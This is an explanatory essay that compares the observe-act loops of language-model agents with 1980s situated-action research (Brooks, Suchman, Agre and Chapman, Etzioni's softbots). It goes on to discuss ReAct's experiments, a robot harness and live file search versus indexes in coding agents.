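# Observe-act loops in language-model agents and their roots in situated action

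## Situated action and the idea of using the world as its own model

Situated action is a school of thought that grew up in anthropology and artificial intelligence (AI) during the 1980s. Its members held that competent behaviour comes mainly from responding to present circumstances, with plans as one resource among others. Some of them applied this principle by building robots and game-playing programs that kept little or no record of their surroundings and checked their sensors again when they needed a fact. Many of today's language-model agents do something similar with files, web pages and databases.

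A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A tool call is a part of its output, written in an agreed format, that requests an action such as opening a file or running a command. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request. The result, such as the file's contents or an error message, is called an observation, and the harness adds it to the transcript, the running text that the model receives at each call. A language-model agent is a model that works through a task in this way, and its observe-act loop is the cycle of reading, acting and reading again. Suppose an agent needs a value from a configuration file it read twenty steps ago. The value is still in the transcript, but another program, a colleague or the agent itself may have changed the file since. If the value has changed, the agent holds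 a stale belief, one that was true when it formed but no longer is. The agent therefore has to choose between relying on the transcript and reading the file again.

### Planning inside a model

Early mobile robots planned their actions using a stored model of their surroundings. The best known is Shakey, which the research institute SRI ran in the late 1960s. Shakey sensed the room and used the readings to build a world model, an internal record of where things were. A planning program then searched for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, using only the model. The room had no further influence until the robot began to carry out the plan. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called this the sense-model-plan-act framework.

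Brooks (1991) opposed the framework, so the account in *Intelligence Without Reason* is not neutral, but its details are damaging. Shakey was painfully slow, even though it had some of the most powerful computers of its day and worked in specially prepared rooms where almost nothing moved. Most of the computing went into perception and model-building, which left little for planning or acting. Now and then, usually once in a run of many hours, a person would secretly move a block. Shakey did not perceive the move as it happened, but it might register the difference later if the block mattered to its current subtask. For the Cart, a comparable robot at Stanford, only the sunlight changed, but the moving shadows upset the robot's estimate of its own position and it failed.

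Philip Agre and David Chapman, graduate students at MIT's AI laboratory, blamed an idea of what a plan is. Agre's *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988) traced the idea to a 1960 psychology book by Miller, Galanter and Pribram, who took a plan to be essentially a computer program for behaviour. Agre and Chapman's *What are plans for?* (1988) described a clever planner that writes out the steps and a simple executing program that carries them out exactly as written. If the executing program runs into trouble, it stops and returns control to the planner.

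Their objections are partly mathematical (Chapman had proved that constructing such plans is intractable in general) and partly drawn from everyday examples. If someone is walking to the kitchen to fetch a pen, the kitchen door might be shut, and a planner that anticipated this could include a branch for it. There might also be a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen, but opportunities like this are much harder to plan for, since almost anything can be one in the right circumstances. A step such as PUT-ON(A,B) also presupposes that the robot can tell which of the blocks in front of it is A, which is easy if every block carries a bar code but otherwise may take a good deal of knowledge and looking.

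A defender of planning could answer that the planner need only specify the broad steps and can leave the details to a library of subplans, each with a guaranteed effect. Agre and Chapman doubted that anyone could write subplans whose guarantees would hold in all circumstances. They also pointed out that the executing program still could not depart from the plan when it was sensible to do so.

### Acting on what is there now

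Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, questioned whether plans control even human action. Her thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), which became a book in 1987, begins by comparing European and Trukese navigators, an example taken from earlier anthropologists. The European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. When something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. The Trukese navigator, from the Pacific, starts with an objective and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the side of the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argued that all action, including the European's, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, a response to circumstances as they arise.

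Plans are still useful on this account. Suchman compared a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can also look at the terrain itself. A plan can be vague without being defective, because the person following it fills in the rest on the spot. But a plan cannot determine the action by itself. The 1987 book puts this more bluntly, in a line quoted by Svein (2023) in *Planer og situert handling*, a set of lecture notes from Oslo: "it is wrong to imagine plans as controlling actions".

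Suchman studied people using a photocopier whose computer-based help system was built on the assumption that users' actions reflect an underlying plan. Suchman analysed their interactions with the machine as one might analyse a conversation, and found that its insensitivity to particular circumstances was both a resource for its designers and its basic limitation. This evidence covers only one machine and its users, and Suchman acknowledged a gap in the theory. If plans do not determine what people do, something else must, and how people fit their actions to a context remained "the outstanding problem".

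Agre and Chapman tried to fill the gap with a working program, Pengi. It illustrates Agre's proposal that an agent gets through everyday life by "continually redeciding what to do", and it plays a commercial video game called Pengo. According to *Situated Activity*, a set of teaching notes from Hampshire College, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. A bee kills the penguin if it gets close enough, and the penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block into it. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) presented the program as engaging in complex and apparently planful activity without explicit models of the world.

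Pengi has a visual system and a simple motor system, connected by a central system of combinational logic, which consists of circuits whose output depends only on their present input. Much of the program's simplicity comes from how it refers to things. A conventional program would give each bee a permanent label, such as BEE-34, and would then have to keep track of which bee on the screen had that label. Pengi instead has entities such as the-bee-I-am-chasing and, in an example Brooks cites, the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now. Agre and Chapman called this deictic representation, after the linguists' word for expressions such as "this" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them and where. It identifies a thing by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing. The bee that is chasing the penguin now may be a different insect from the one that was chasing it two minutes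 ago, but this makes no difference to getting away, so Pengi doesn't have to solve the hard problem of tracking each bee's identity over time.

In one position in the game, the penguin needs to hit a bee with an ice cube, but no cube is in line with the bee. One cube, if kicked to the right, would slide until it struck another and stopped in line with the bee. A planner would write four steps: go to the left of the cube, kick it, go round to the top, and kick it again. The program executing the plan would then have to keep checking a long list of conditions to make sure the plan still applied. Pengi follows no plan and works out each move from the scene as it stands. This does not rule out foresight. Agre and Chapman insisted that improvising involves ideas about what might happen next, and they complained of a reader who took them to deny it. Pengi also has some memory, since its visual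 system keeps some state, as Chapman (1989) had to point out to a critic, Matthew Ginsberg, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. Pengi also has the advantage that the game's whole board is on the screen.

Brooks's robots had no such view of their surroundings, which they had to share with people. In *Intelligence without Representation*, an essay that circulated from 1987, Brooks recommended that a robot sense its environment often, so that its information is never old, and continually check the world to see whether the preconditions for pursuing each goal hold. The robot can then drop a goal when its preconditions no longer hold and take one up when they happen to be met. Because the robot does not depend on one central model, an error in such a model cannot make the whole system fail at once. The 1991 paper sums this up as "The world is its own best model." The reasoning is that a robot among moving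 people has to respond in time, and a complete model takes too long to compute. Since the world has some continuity, the robot can sense the information it needs when it needs it instead of storing it.

Brooks put this into practice with his subsumption architecture. A robot's program consists of layers, each producing one behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles. The layers run in parallel, and designers add new ones to a network that already works. The first such robot, Allen, used sonar to avoid people and walls while a higher layer chose where to go. Brooks reported that Allen did better than the Cart on comparable tasks, with much less computation. The comparison does not extend to Shakey, which performed a different kind of task.

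Herbert, which Jon Connell described in 1989, carried the idea further. Its job was to wander about looking for soda cans, pick one up and bring it back to the starting point. No part of its program kept any information for longer than three seconds, and the behaviours sent one another no messages. They coordinated through the world:

- A laser scanner found something shaped like a can, and the wheels turned the robot until its arm was lined up in front of it.
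- The arm's program received no signal that a can was ready. It monitored the wheels, and when they stopped turning it started the arm.
- Sensors on the arm located the can, and the arm moved the hand until there was a finger on either side.
- The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close. The closing of the hand made the arm retract.

Because no step depended on what Herbert had done before, a person could put a can into the robot's hand and it would carry on as though it had found the can itself. Herbert also relied on sensing to find its way home. It had one set of navigation rules for the outward trip and another for the return, with rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", and the gap between its fingers determined which set applied. That gap was the robot's only record that the errand was half done, and it needed no other because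 it could sense whether it was holding a can.

Brooks reports that Herbert reliably found cans in some tens of trials, made more than a hundred pick-ups, navigated for many hours, and combined all of these steps in a single run. One complete run is weak evidence for the whole sequence, though this was partly a hardware problem, since the robot's chips worked loose within 15 minutes on average. The more lasting lesson may be that Herbert appeared to onlookers to be planning paths and building maps when it was doing neither.

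Brooks objected to a central model that the whole system consults, and to programs that manipulate symbols standing for things in the world. Critics thought he opposed all representation, but he called that criticism invalid. A layer may keep a partial model, as long as it extracts only the aspects of the world that matter to its own task. Toto, a robot built by Maja Mataric in the same laboratory, wandered through offices, built a map of landmarks such as walls and corridors, and used the map to navigate between places. It also compared the landmarks it detected with those the map predicted. Brooks also rejected the compromise of putting a conventional planner on top of a reactive system, which he thought only postponed the planner's difficulties. He expected his approach to account for human intelligence as well, but acknowledged that this was an empirical question.

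### Software as a real environment

Brooks also argued that agents need physical bodies, because only a physical robot forces its designer to face every difficulty of acting in the world, and only physical contact gives a system's symbols any meaning. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, disagreed. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) argued that researchers can study complete agents in real environments without robots, because an operating system or a database is a real environment too. Experiments there are cheap, and researchers can study planning and knowledge without having to deal with the mechanics of perception and movement. Etzioni called these agents softbots, short for software robots.

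The Washington group's first softbot, named Rodney, worked in the UNIX operating system. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) treats UNIX commands as the softbot's effectors and sensors, like those of a robot. Its effectors are commands that change something, such as mv, which moves or renames a file, and compress, which shrinks one. Its sensors are commands that report something, such as ls, which lists the contents of a directory, and pwd, which gives the directory in which the softbot is working. Coding agents built on language models still issue some of the same commands. The two difficulties the group met are also still familiar. The environment is too large for any agent to model in full, and stored beliefs about it often go out of date because users log in and out and rename or delete files without notice.

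Etzioni and colleagues did not draw Brooks's conclusion from this. They distinguished Rodney from a "Brooksian Creature" and gave it explicit goals, a planner and a central store of beliefs, roughly what Brooks had rejected. They changed how it planned. In Rodney's planning language, a statement can be true, false or unknown, and each command's description separates what the command changes from what it reveals. The planner can run a step before the plan is complete and use the result to work out the rest.

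The language also distinguishes a goal of finding something out from a goal of making it true. If someone asks Rodney to find the file named core-dump and delete it, a planner without this distinction could satisfy the first half of the request by renaming paper.tex to core-dump, and would then delete the paper.

The group's later Internet Softbot had to decide when it had gathered enough information. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives the example of a request to send some budget memos to "Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). Even if the softbot has a record of one Mitchell there, it cannot infer that there are no others, because its knowledge of people on the internet is so incomplete. So it queries the university's computer for everyone of that name, and asks the user to choose if there are several. It then records that it knows all the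 Mitchells at CMU, which saves it from repeating the query and remains true until another Mitchell joins the university.

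## How the observe-act loop works and how far it resembles a reactive robot

Etzioni's softbots had a planner and a separate store of beliefs. A basic language-model agent has neither. It has a model, a transcript and a harness that repeats a short cycle:

```
transcript = instructions + task
repeat:
    output = model(transcript)
    add output to transcript
    if output contains no tool call: stop
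    observation = result of running the tool call
    add observation to transcript
```

The loop stops when the model produces an output without a tool call, whether or not the task is done. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that last output is a message to the user. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* gives the example "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote the choice of each action as a formula:

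aₜ ~ π(aₜ | cₜ), where cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here o₁ is the first observation, a₁ is the action that followed it, and so on up to the latest observation, oₜ. Together they make up cₜ, everything the agent has seen and done so far. The policy, π, uses cₜ to give each possible action a probability, and the agent draws its next action from those probabilities. For a purely reactive agent, the formula would be aₜ = f(oₜ), with the latest observation as the only input.

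The model starts each call from "the same blank slate", as the programmer Simon Willison puts it, so the software around it has to store the conversation and resend all of it. Codex does this on every pass through the loop. Vaughan (2026), in *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained*, attributes the choice to privacy, because some business customers cannot let OpenAI keep their conversations on its servers. Resending gets more expensive as the task goes on, and it makes the transcript the agent's only memory of the task, apart from anything it has written to files.

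Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test called test_total. The test expects a discounted price of 90 and gets 100.

| Step | Action | Observation | Read again | Carried forward in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run test_total | Fails: expected 90, got 100 | Nothing | The task and the test's name |
| 2 | Open invoice.py | The code looks up a setting called "discount" | Nothing | The two prices |
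| 3 | Open settings.toml | The setting is called "discount_rate" and its value is 0.1 | Nothing | The name the code looks up |
| 4 | Change the name in invoice.py | The edit succeeds | Nothing | The wording of the code and the setting's real name |
| 5 | Open invoice.py | The new line is in place | The code | The intended change |
| 6 | Run test_total | Passes | The test result | The test's name |

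If the model received only the latest observation, at step 4 it would have the settings file but no record of the task, the test or the code. The step works because the transcript contains two facts from earlier steps, but this also makes it the step most vulnerable to outdated information. If a colleague had renamed the setting again after step 3, the agent would have written the wrong name. Opening invoice.py at step 5 would not reveal the mistake, since the file would contain what the agent meant to write. Running the test would reveal it, because the program reads the current settings file.

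### ReAct and what its experiments tested

Yao and colleagues' main addition was to let the model write notes between actions. They enlarged the set of possible actions from A, the actions the environment accepts, to A ∪ L, where L is all of language. An action from L, which they called a thought, goes into the transcript but changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation. A typical thought is that the agent has found the spray bottle and needs to pick it up next. They got this behaviour mostly without further training. They wrote a few worked examples by hand, put them at the start of the transcript, and had PaLM-540B, a large Google model, continue in the same style.

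One set of experiments used ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, where the agent types actions such as "go to cabinet 1" and reads what is there. ReAct completed 71% of 134 games with the best of six sets of examples and 57% on average, so the choice of examples mattered a good deal. Without thoughts, the same agent completed 45% at best and tended to lose track of the state of the house. In one game, it looked in a sink that held no pepper shaker, then kept producing actions that assumed the pepper shaker was there.

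Both of these agents ran the observe-act loop, so the comparison measures what thoughts add to the loop, not what observations add. The question-answering experiments come closer to measuring the effect of observations. They compared ReAct, which could search Wikipedia, with chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons in writing using only what it learned in training. On Fever, a set of factual claims to check, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain-of-thought 56.3%. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored slightly lower, with 27.4% against 29.4%.

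The search tool was weak by design, which may explain part of the HotpotQA result. Yao and colleagues checked 200 of the answers by hand, half of them wrong, and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain-of-thought's, and included cases in which the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Combining the methods gave the best results. On HotpotQA, for example, the agent scored 35.1% when it searched first and, if it ran out of steps, fell back on a majority vote among 21 chain-of-thought answers.

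Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, doubted that the thoughts were responsible for the ALFWorld results. They reran the game with newer models and changed only the worked examples. One version put all of an example's thoughts at the beginning instead of between the actions. Another replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase that had no information about the task. A third kept the thoughts but took both examples from a different kind of task, such as examining an object when the agent had to put one somewhere. The table gives the percentage of games each model completed.

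| Model | Original ReAct examples | Thoughts gathered at the start | Stock phrase for thoughts | Examples from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues concluded that neither where the thoughts are placed nor what they contain explains ReAct's performance. This fits the three GPT models better than it fits Claude Opus, which was the strongest of the four with the original examples but whose score fell from 34 games out of 60 to 18 when its examples contained only the stock phrase. The last column provides much stronger evidence. The tasks share most of their actions, yet every model's performance collapsed without an example of the right kind, which suggests that these models were largely imitating the examples.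 The evidence comes from one text game and from models of early 2024. In every version, the agent still took one action at a time and read the result, so the experiment is evidence against ReAct's explanation of why thoughts help but has little bearing on whether observing helps.

Nobody outside Google could repeat the original runs exactly. Dutta and Hsiao (2024), in *Towards Autonomous Agents*, note that PaLM-540B was not publicly available and that OpenAI had shut down the GPT-3 model Yao and colleagues also used. They instead ran eight small open models for twelve hours each, and these solved between 8% and 62% of the games they got through. Some models kept trying to take an object from a place where it was not until they reached the 50-step limit.

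### The same loop in a 2026 robot

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, use a coding agent's loop to control a robot. In their harness, Thea, each of the robot's abilities, such as navigating or picking something up, is a tool, and the model chooses among the tools as a coding agent chooses among commands. The model must make exactly one tool call per turn, and if it outputs more, the published loop runs only the first. Wang and colleagues call this the reactive principle. They argue, much as Brooks might have, that physical actions and their consequences are hard to predict, so the model should observe the outcome of each action before choosing the next.

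Thea also changes what the model reads. Its instructions and tool descriptions stay the same throughout a task, and the record of past actions and results grows as it does in a coding agent. But before every call, the harness replaces the camera images, the distances to nearby obstacles and the summary of where things are with new ones. The policy therefore depends on the whole history of actions but only on the latest sensor readings, which puts Thea between the two formulas above.

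Wang and colleagues argue that a software agent has two advantages over a robot. It can read a file exactly, and its commands report whether they succeeded. Thea makes up for the lack of exact reads with a persistent record of objects, and for the lack of success reports with an evaluator that the harness runs after every attempt to handle an object. Wang and colleagues also say that a coding agent can take in the entire state of its environment at any moment, which seems overstated, since the softbot group found UNIX too large to model in full.

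They also work out how much checking should help. Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p. Without checking, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Now let an evaluator judge each attempt correctly with probability α, and let the robot try again whenever the verdict is failure, up to k attempts in all. A retry follows either a real failure that the evaluator catches or a success that it misjudges, so its probability is r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α. The chance that the step ends in a success which the evaluator also recognises is then

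p* = pα(1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r)

and the whole task succeeds with probability (p*)ⁿ. With p = 0.85 and up to five attempts, a task of ten steps succeeds about 20% of the time without checking, about 82% with an evaluator that is right nine times in ten, and over 99% with a perfect one. An evaluator that guesses at random is no help at all.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues consider this conservative for a well-designed harness, because the agent can learn why an attempt failed and adjust the next one. But the assumption is optimistic for an agent that repeats the same failed action, as Dutta and Hsiao's small models did.

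### Point by point against a Brooks robot

Herbert, the can-collecting robot, remembered almost nothing, while a language-model agent may keep a fact for hundreds of steps. An agent with a transcript is not a simple reactive agent under the classification in Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, because a simple reactive agent chooses from its current perception and ignores the history. Botti (2025) applies this classification to current systems in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*. The word "reactive" has since taken on a looser meaning. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) discusses language agents that map "observation history directly to action" under the heading of reactive and reflective agents, and calls this the dominant design.

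A language-model agent also differs from a reactive robot in having an explicit goal. The goal is a sentence near the top of the transcript, and the user can replace it by typing another. Brooks held that a robot's goals need not be explicit anywhere in its program, and an observer could only infer what Herbert was trying to do.

The agent's reasoning is also in words, and those words affect what it does. In one ALFWorld game, an agent that had been failing finished the task after Yao and colleagues deleted a false sentence from one of its thoughts and added hints to another. The words can also mislead the agent. After each failed attempt, Dutta and Hsiao's agent wrote a correction, which the harness included in the next attempt. In one game it wrote that it had been stuck looking for a lettuce in the fridge and would try something different if it got stuck again. It then went back to the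 fridge in attempt after attempt, though there was no lettuce there. Herbert could not have made this mistake because it had nowhere to store such a belief.

A Brooks robot had only the knowledge its designers had built into its layers, so it had to search by wandering about. A language model has a great deal of general knowledge from its training. This helps in ALFWorld, where an agent looking for a desk lamp does well to try the desks first. It still has to look to find out whether the lamp is there.

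The resemblance is weakest on speed. Each layer of a Brooks robot linked sensing to movement quickly, whereas a language model has to process a long transcript before every action. This delay is tolerable in software because a file usually doesn't change in the meantime. In Thea, the model chooses what to do, and lower-level controllers handle the continuous movement. Before the robot's base moves, a separate safety check measures the distances around it again and can block the movement. The model cannot override this check, which works more like one of Brooks's layers than anything the model does.

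The remaining point of comparison, central control, may matter most. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) reduces Brooks's various statements of his proposal to a strategic recommendation to start with intelligent agents and a requirement to build them without a central controlling agent. A language-model agent is built around such a controller, since one model reads everything and chooses every action. The agent gets current facts from its environment, as Brooks advised, but it doesn't follow his advice on design. Suchman's account of plans is a better match, because an agent that writes a plan into its transcript and then departs from it is using the plan as one resource among others.

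### Ginsberg's argument against reacting

Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* (1989) gave a mathematical reason to think that no agent could rely on reactions alone. He defined a universal plan as a function from every possible situation to an action the agent can carry out immediately. Marcel Schoppers had proposed that designers work out such plans in advance, so that a robot could use its sensor readings to look up the right action in a kind of table.

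Suppose the robot has n yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings can occur. There are then 2ⁿ situations, more than a billion for thirty sensors. If the robot can switch each of a actions on or off, there are (2ᵃ) to the power 2ⁿ possible universal plans. Ginsberg compared this with the number of circuits that could implement one. In a circuit of g two-input gates, each gate can be one of 16 types and each of the 2g + a connections can come from any of g + n sources, so there are at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ circuits. For there to be as many circuits as plans, g has to grow exponentially with n. Most universal plans therefore need circuits far too large to build. Settling for roughly the right action hardly helps, because a circuit that decides only whether to act has the same problem.

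In one of Ginsberg's examples, the task is to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! (362,880) arrangements. In another, a baby keeps moving the first block while someone fetches the second. A person would soon try something new, such as carrying both blocks together or shutting the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice might depend on whose baby it is. Ginsberg accepted that an approximate table could play a video game, as Pengi did, but thought this suitable only for activities that need no thought. For other activities, he thought an agent had to observe and think before acting. He did not object to preparing for likely contingencies. Nils Nilsson proposed letting one entry in the table be "plan". Ginsberg agreed that this would work but thought it gave up most of the idea, since the table would then only store plans made earlier.

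Chapman replied that the counting argument would also show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The argument concerns arbitrary functions, but real tasks have structure that makes most distinctions irrelevant. Pengi also had a small memory, so its actions did not depend only on its current sensor readings, and Chapman denied that it was reactive at all.

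Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in a day. It solves the fruitcake problem, and more generally copies any stack of blocks it is shown, using a central circuit of 152 gates. Its visual system can place and move a handful of markers on the scene. Blockhead puts one marker at the bottom of the stack to be copied and reads the letter there. It puts a second marker on another block with the same letter, then moves a third up from that block to find the top of the pile on it. It moves the pile to the table one block at a time, without identifying the blocks, and then puts the matching block in place. The 45 blocks in Chapman's demonstration could be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them.

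Ginsberg could answer with the complaint he had already made about Nilsson's program, that it relied on sensors designed for the problem. Chapman maintained that Blockhead's visual operations, apart from reading letters, were general ones that human vision also has. But he acknowledged that they had direct access to the program's data about the blocks, which made vision much easier than it really is. The disagreement was therefore partly about how much of the problem perception solved, since a small table of reactions is enough if perception has already picked out the few things that matter.

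Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, took a more moderate position. Storing reactions to classes of situations lets an agent respond faster but takes more space, a familiar trade-off in computing. Schoppers placed Ginsberg at one extreme of this trade-off and considered both extremes undesirable, but defended using more space than Ginsberg would.

The counting argument applies to a language model's neural network as much as to a circuit. If the model's weights take up B bits, there are at most 2ᴮ policies it could have, a tiny fraction of the functions from transcripts to actions. Training has to find one that behaves well in the situations that actually come up. This is Chapman's appeal to structure, except that training finds the structure and nobody has to design the markers by hand. Chapman had said that Pengi's real weaknesses were that it was limited to one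 domain, did not improve with practice and was blind to some kinds of new situation. He had hoped that learning might address all three.

The loop does, however, fit Ginsberg's view that an agent should think before acting. ReAct's thoughts are close to Nilsson's "plan" entry: the agent can choose to reason as its next step, and the result goes into the transcript for later choices. The model stays the same size, but the agent can spend more computation on a harder case, which is how Ginsberg distinguished cognitive activity from other activity. His worry about approximate plans still applies. An agent has to recognise when its ready-made response will not work, and the agent that kept returning to the fridge failed to recognise this even though it could reason.

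### Influence and resemblance

None of this shows that language-model agents descend from situated action. Yao and colleagues do not cite Brooks, Suchman, Agre or Chapman in the ReAct paper. They trace the idea of combining action with verbal reasoning to psychologists, chiefly Lev Vygotsky on inner speech and Alan Baddeley on working memory. The closest earlier system they name is Inner Monologue, a 2022 robot system that fed descriptions of the scene back to a language model as it worked, and they say that ReAct builds on it. Situated action may have influenced ReAct without being cited, especially since feedback loops are so widespread in robotics, but the documented influence comes from language models that controlled robots, not from the critics of planning.

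Most published links to this earlier work were made later, in retrospect. Botti complains that enthusiasm for "agentic AI" overlooks decades of research on agents, including the cycle of perceiving, thinking and acting. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) discusses Brooks, situated action, and Agre and Chapman as correctives to detached planning, then argues that an agent acting on someone's behalf needs to know when to do nothing as well as how to respond. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) quote Brooks's line about the world being its own best model and discuss Pengi, but they think research on large language models has largely neglected this tradition. They see more of it in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, but even there they warn against mistaking a similar structure for the same theory.

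Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used coding agents to test Suchman's claim that plans are resources for action. They analysed 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used these agents on their own projects. In the 2,646 sessions with both a stated plan and a log of actions, the agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had said they would take. How far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the code it had written.

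The measurement is rough. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted steps into six broad types, such as reading and writing, so an agent that planned to edit one file and edited another would count as having kept to its plan. About a fifth of the planned steps in a sample they checked by hand were not in the agent's text, an error that would make agents seem to abandon more steps than they did. The result is what Suchman would expect, but it does not show which of the two schools is right, since a conventional planner that replanned whenever something unexpected happened would also abandon steps.

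## Searching live files instead of keeping an index

Before a coding agent can fix a bug, it has to find the code responsible. It can consult an index of the codebase built beforehand, or it can search the current files. Companies sell agents of both kinds, which makes code search the clearest current example of the choice between consulting a stored model and observing the world directly. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) associates the index with code editor assistants, such as Cursor, and live search with command-line assistants, such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

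### How an index works and how it goes out of date

The usual kind is an embedding index, which works in five steps:

1. A program cuts every file into chunks, for example of a thousand characters each.
2. An encoder, a neural network trained for the purpose, converts each chunk into an embedding. This is a long list of numbers, and chunks with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A database stores each embedding with the chunk's text and its place in the file.
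4. When the agent sends a query, such as "where do we apply price reductions?", the encoder converts that into an embedding too.
5. The database ranks the chunks by their similarity to the query, and the text of the best matches goes into the transcript.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, treated as vectors:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

Here q is the query's embedding and c is the chunk's, and a value near 1 means they point in almost the same direction. Because the method compares meaning, this query can find a function called apply_discount even though the query doesn't contain the word "discount". The method is worse at following an exact name from one file to another, and a cut between chunks can separate a function from its class.

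Every chunk in the database is a copy, so if a colleague renames apply_discount to apply_rebate, queries will return the old text under the old name until the program processes that file again. The results don't show that the entry is stale.

An index can be updated without being rebuilt from scratch. *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes an index for a coding agent called SuperCoder that finds changes with a Merkle tree. Each file gets a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and each folder gets one computed from the fingerprints of everything inside it. If a folder's fingerprint has not changed, neither has anything in it, and the program can skip it. Otherwise the program follows only the branches that differ and reprocesses the affected chunks. This greatly shortens the delay before the index matches the files but does not remove it, and an agent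 editing code changes the files itself every few steps.

### How an agent finds the same code without one

An agent that searches live files needs little more than commands to list a folder, search text and read a file. The standard text-search command, grep, prints every line that contains a given string or pattern. Suppose a user wants returning customers to get a larger discount. The agent lists the top folder and finds a subfolder called billing. It searches that folder for "discount" and gets a dozen lines, each with its file name and line number. One of them calls a function named get_rate, so the agent searches for its definition and reads the code around it. The agent uses each result to choose its next search, and each result shows what the file contains at the time of the search.

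The agent's choice of search terms replaces the encoder here. If "discount" finds nothing, the agent can try "rebate" or "price_cut". To measure how much this helps, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, compared an encoder with BM25, a standard formula that ranks files by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. On a 0-to-1 scale of ranking quality, the encoder led by 0.121 on carefully written bug reports, mostly because BM25 was ranking chunks cut to suit the encoder. When BM25 ranked whole files, the encoder's lead fell to 0.034. When a language model added likely function and file names to the query, BM25 led by 0.081.

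Xue and colleagues also gave an agent different search tools on 96 tasks. The share of tasks in which it edited exactly the right files varied by no more than about 4 percentage points between tools. On a subset of 30 tasks, that share ranged from 3% to 30% across four set-ups using three language models. The choice of model therefore mattered much more than the choice of search tool.

Guessing the right search terms is easier in a familiar codebase, and most coding benchmarks use popular open-source projects that may have been in the models' training data. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests the effect of familiarity by changing how a codebase is presented without changing what the code does. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring and locating code. Live search therefore depends partly on what the model learned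 in training, as the search for a desk lamp in ALFWorld did. A wrong guess about where to look usually leads only to a failed search, whereas outdated information from an index can end up in the fix.

### Claude Code's design

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses live search. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) gives two main reasons. First, the agent runs on the developer's own machine, so nobody has to build an index, maintain it or upload it to a server. Second, in large organisations the programs that update an index can fall behind the engineers, so a query may return a function the team renamed two weeks ago or a module it has since deleted. Anthropic sells Claude Code and gives no figures for how often this happens. This second argument is strongest against an index that updates slowly and much weaker against one like SuperCoder's.

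Anthropic also admits that the approach works best when the agent already has a rough indication of where to look. Everything a search returns takes up space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. An agent told to find every instance of a vague pattern in a billion lines of code would fill the window before starting the work. Even a search for a common function name can return thousands of matches, and the agent then has to open files to find out which matter.

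Claude Code saves space through what Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls "just in time" loading. The agent keeps file paths, stored queries and web links in its transcript and loads the contents only when it needs them. With a large database, it can write a query, save the results to a file and read just the first or last few lines. File paths also suggest what files are for, since test_utils.py in a folder of tests probably has a different purpose from a file of the same name among the core code.

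A path also stays accurate for longer than a copy of the file's contents. Any edit makes the copy out of date, but the path becomes wrong only when someone moves, renames or deletes the file. Trying to open it then usually produces an error the agent can read. Once the agent has opened a file, the copy in its transcript can still become out of date. Anthropic acknowledges that exploring this way is slower than retrieving prepared data, and that an agent without good guidance can waste its context window on dead ends.

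Much of that guidance comes from a file called CLAUDE.md, where developers record how the project works. Claude Code loads it at the start of every session. If the folder names explain little, Anthropic recommends adding a codebase map, a list of the top-level folders with a line on what each contains. The agent loads additional notes in subfolders when it reaches them.

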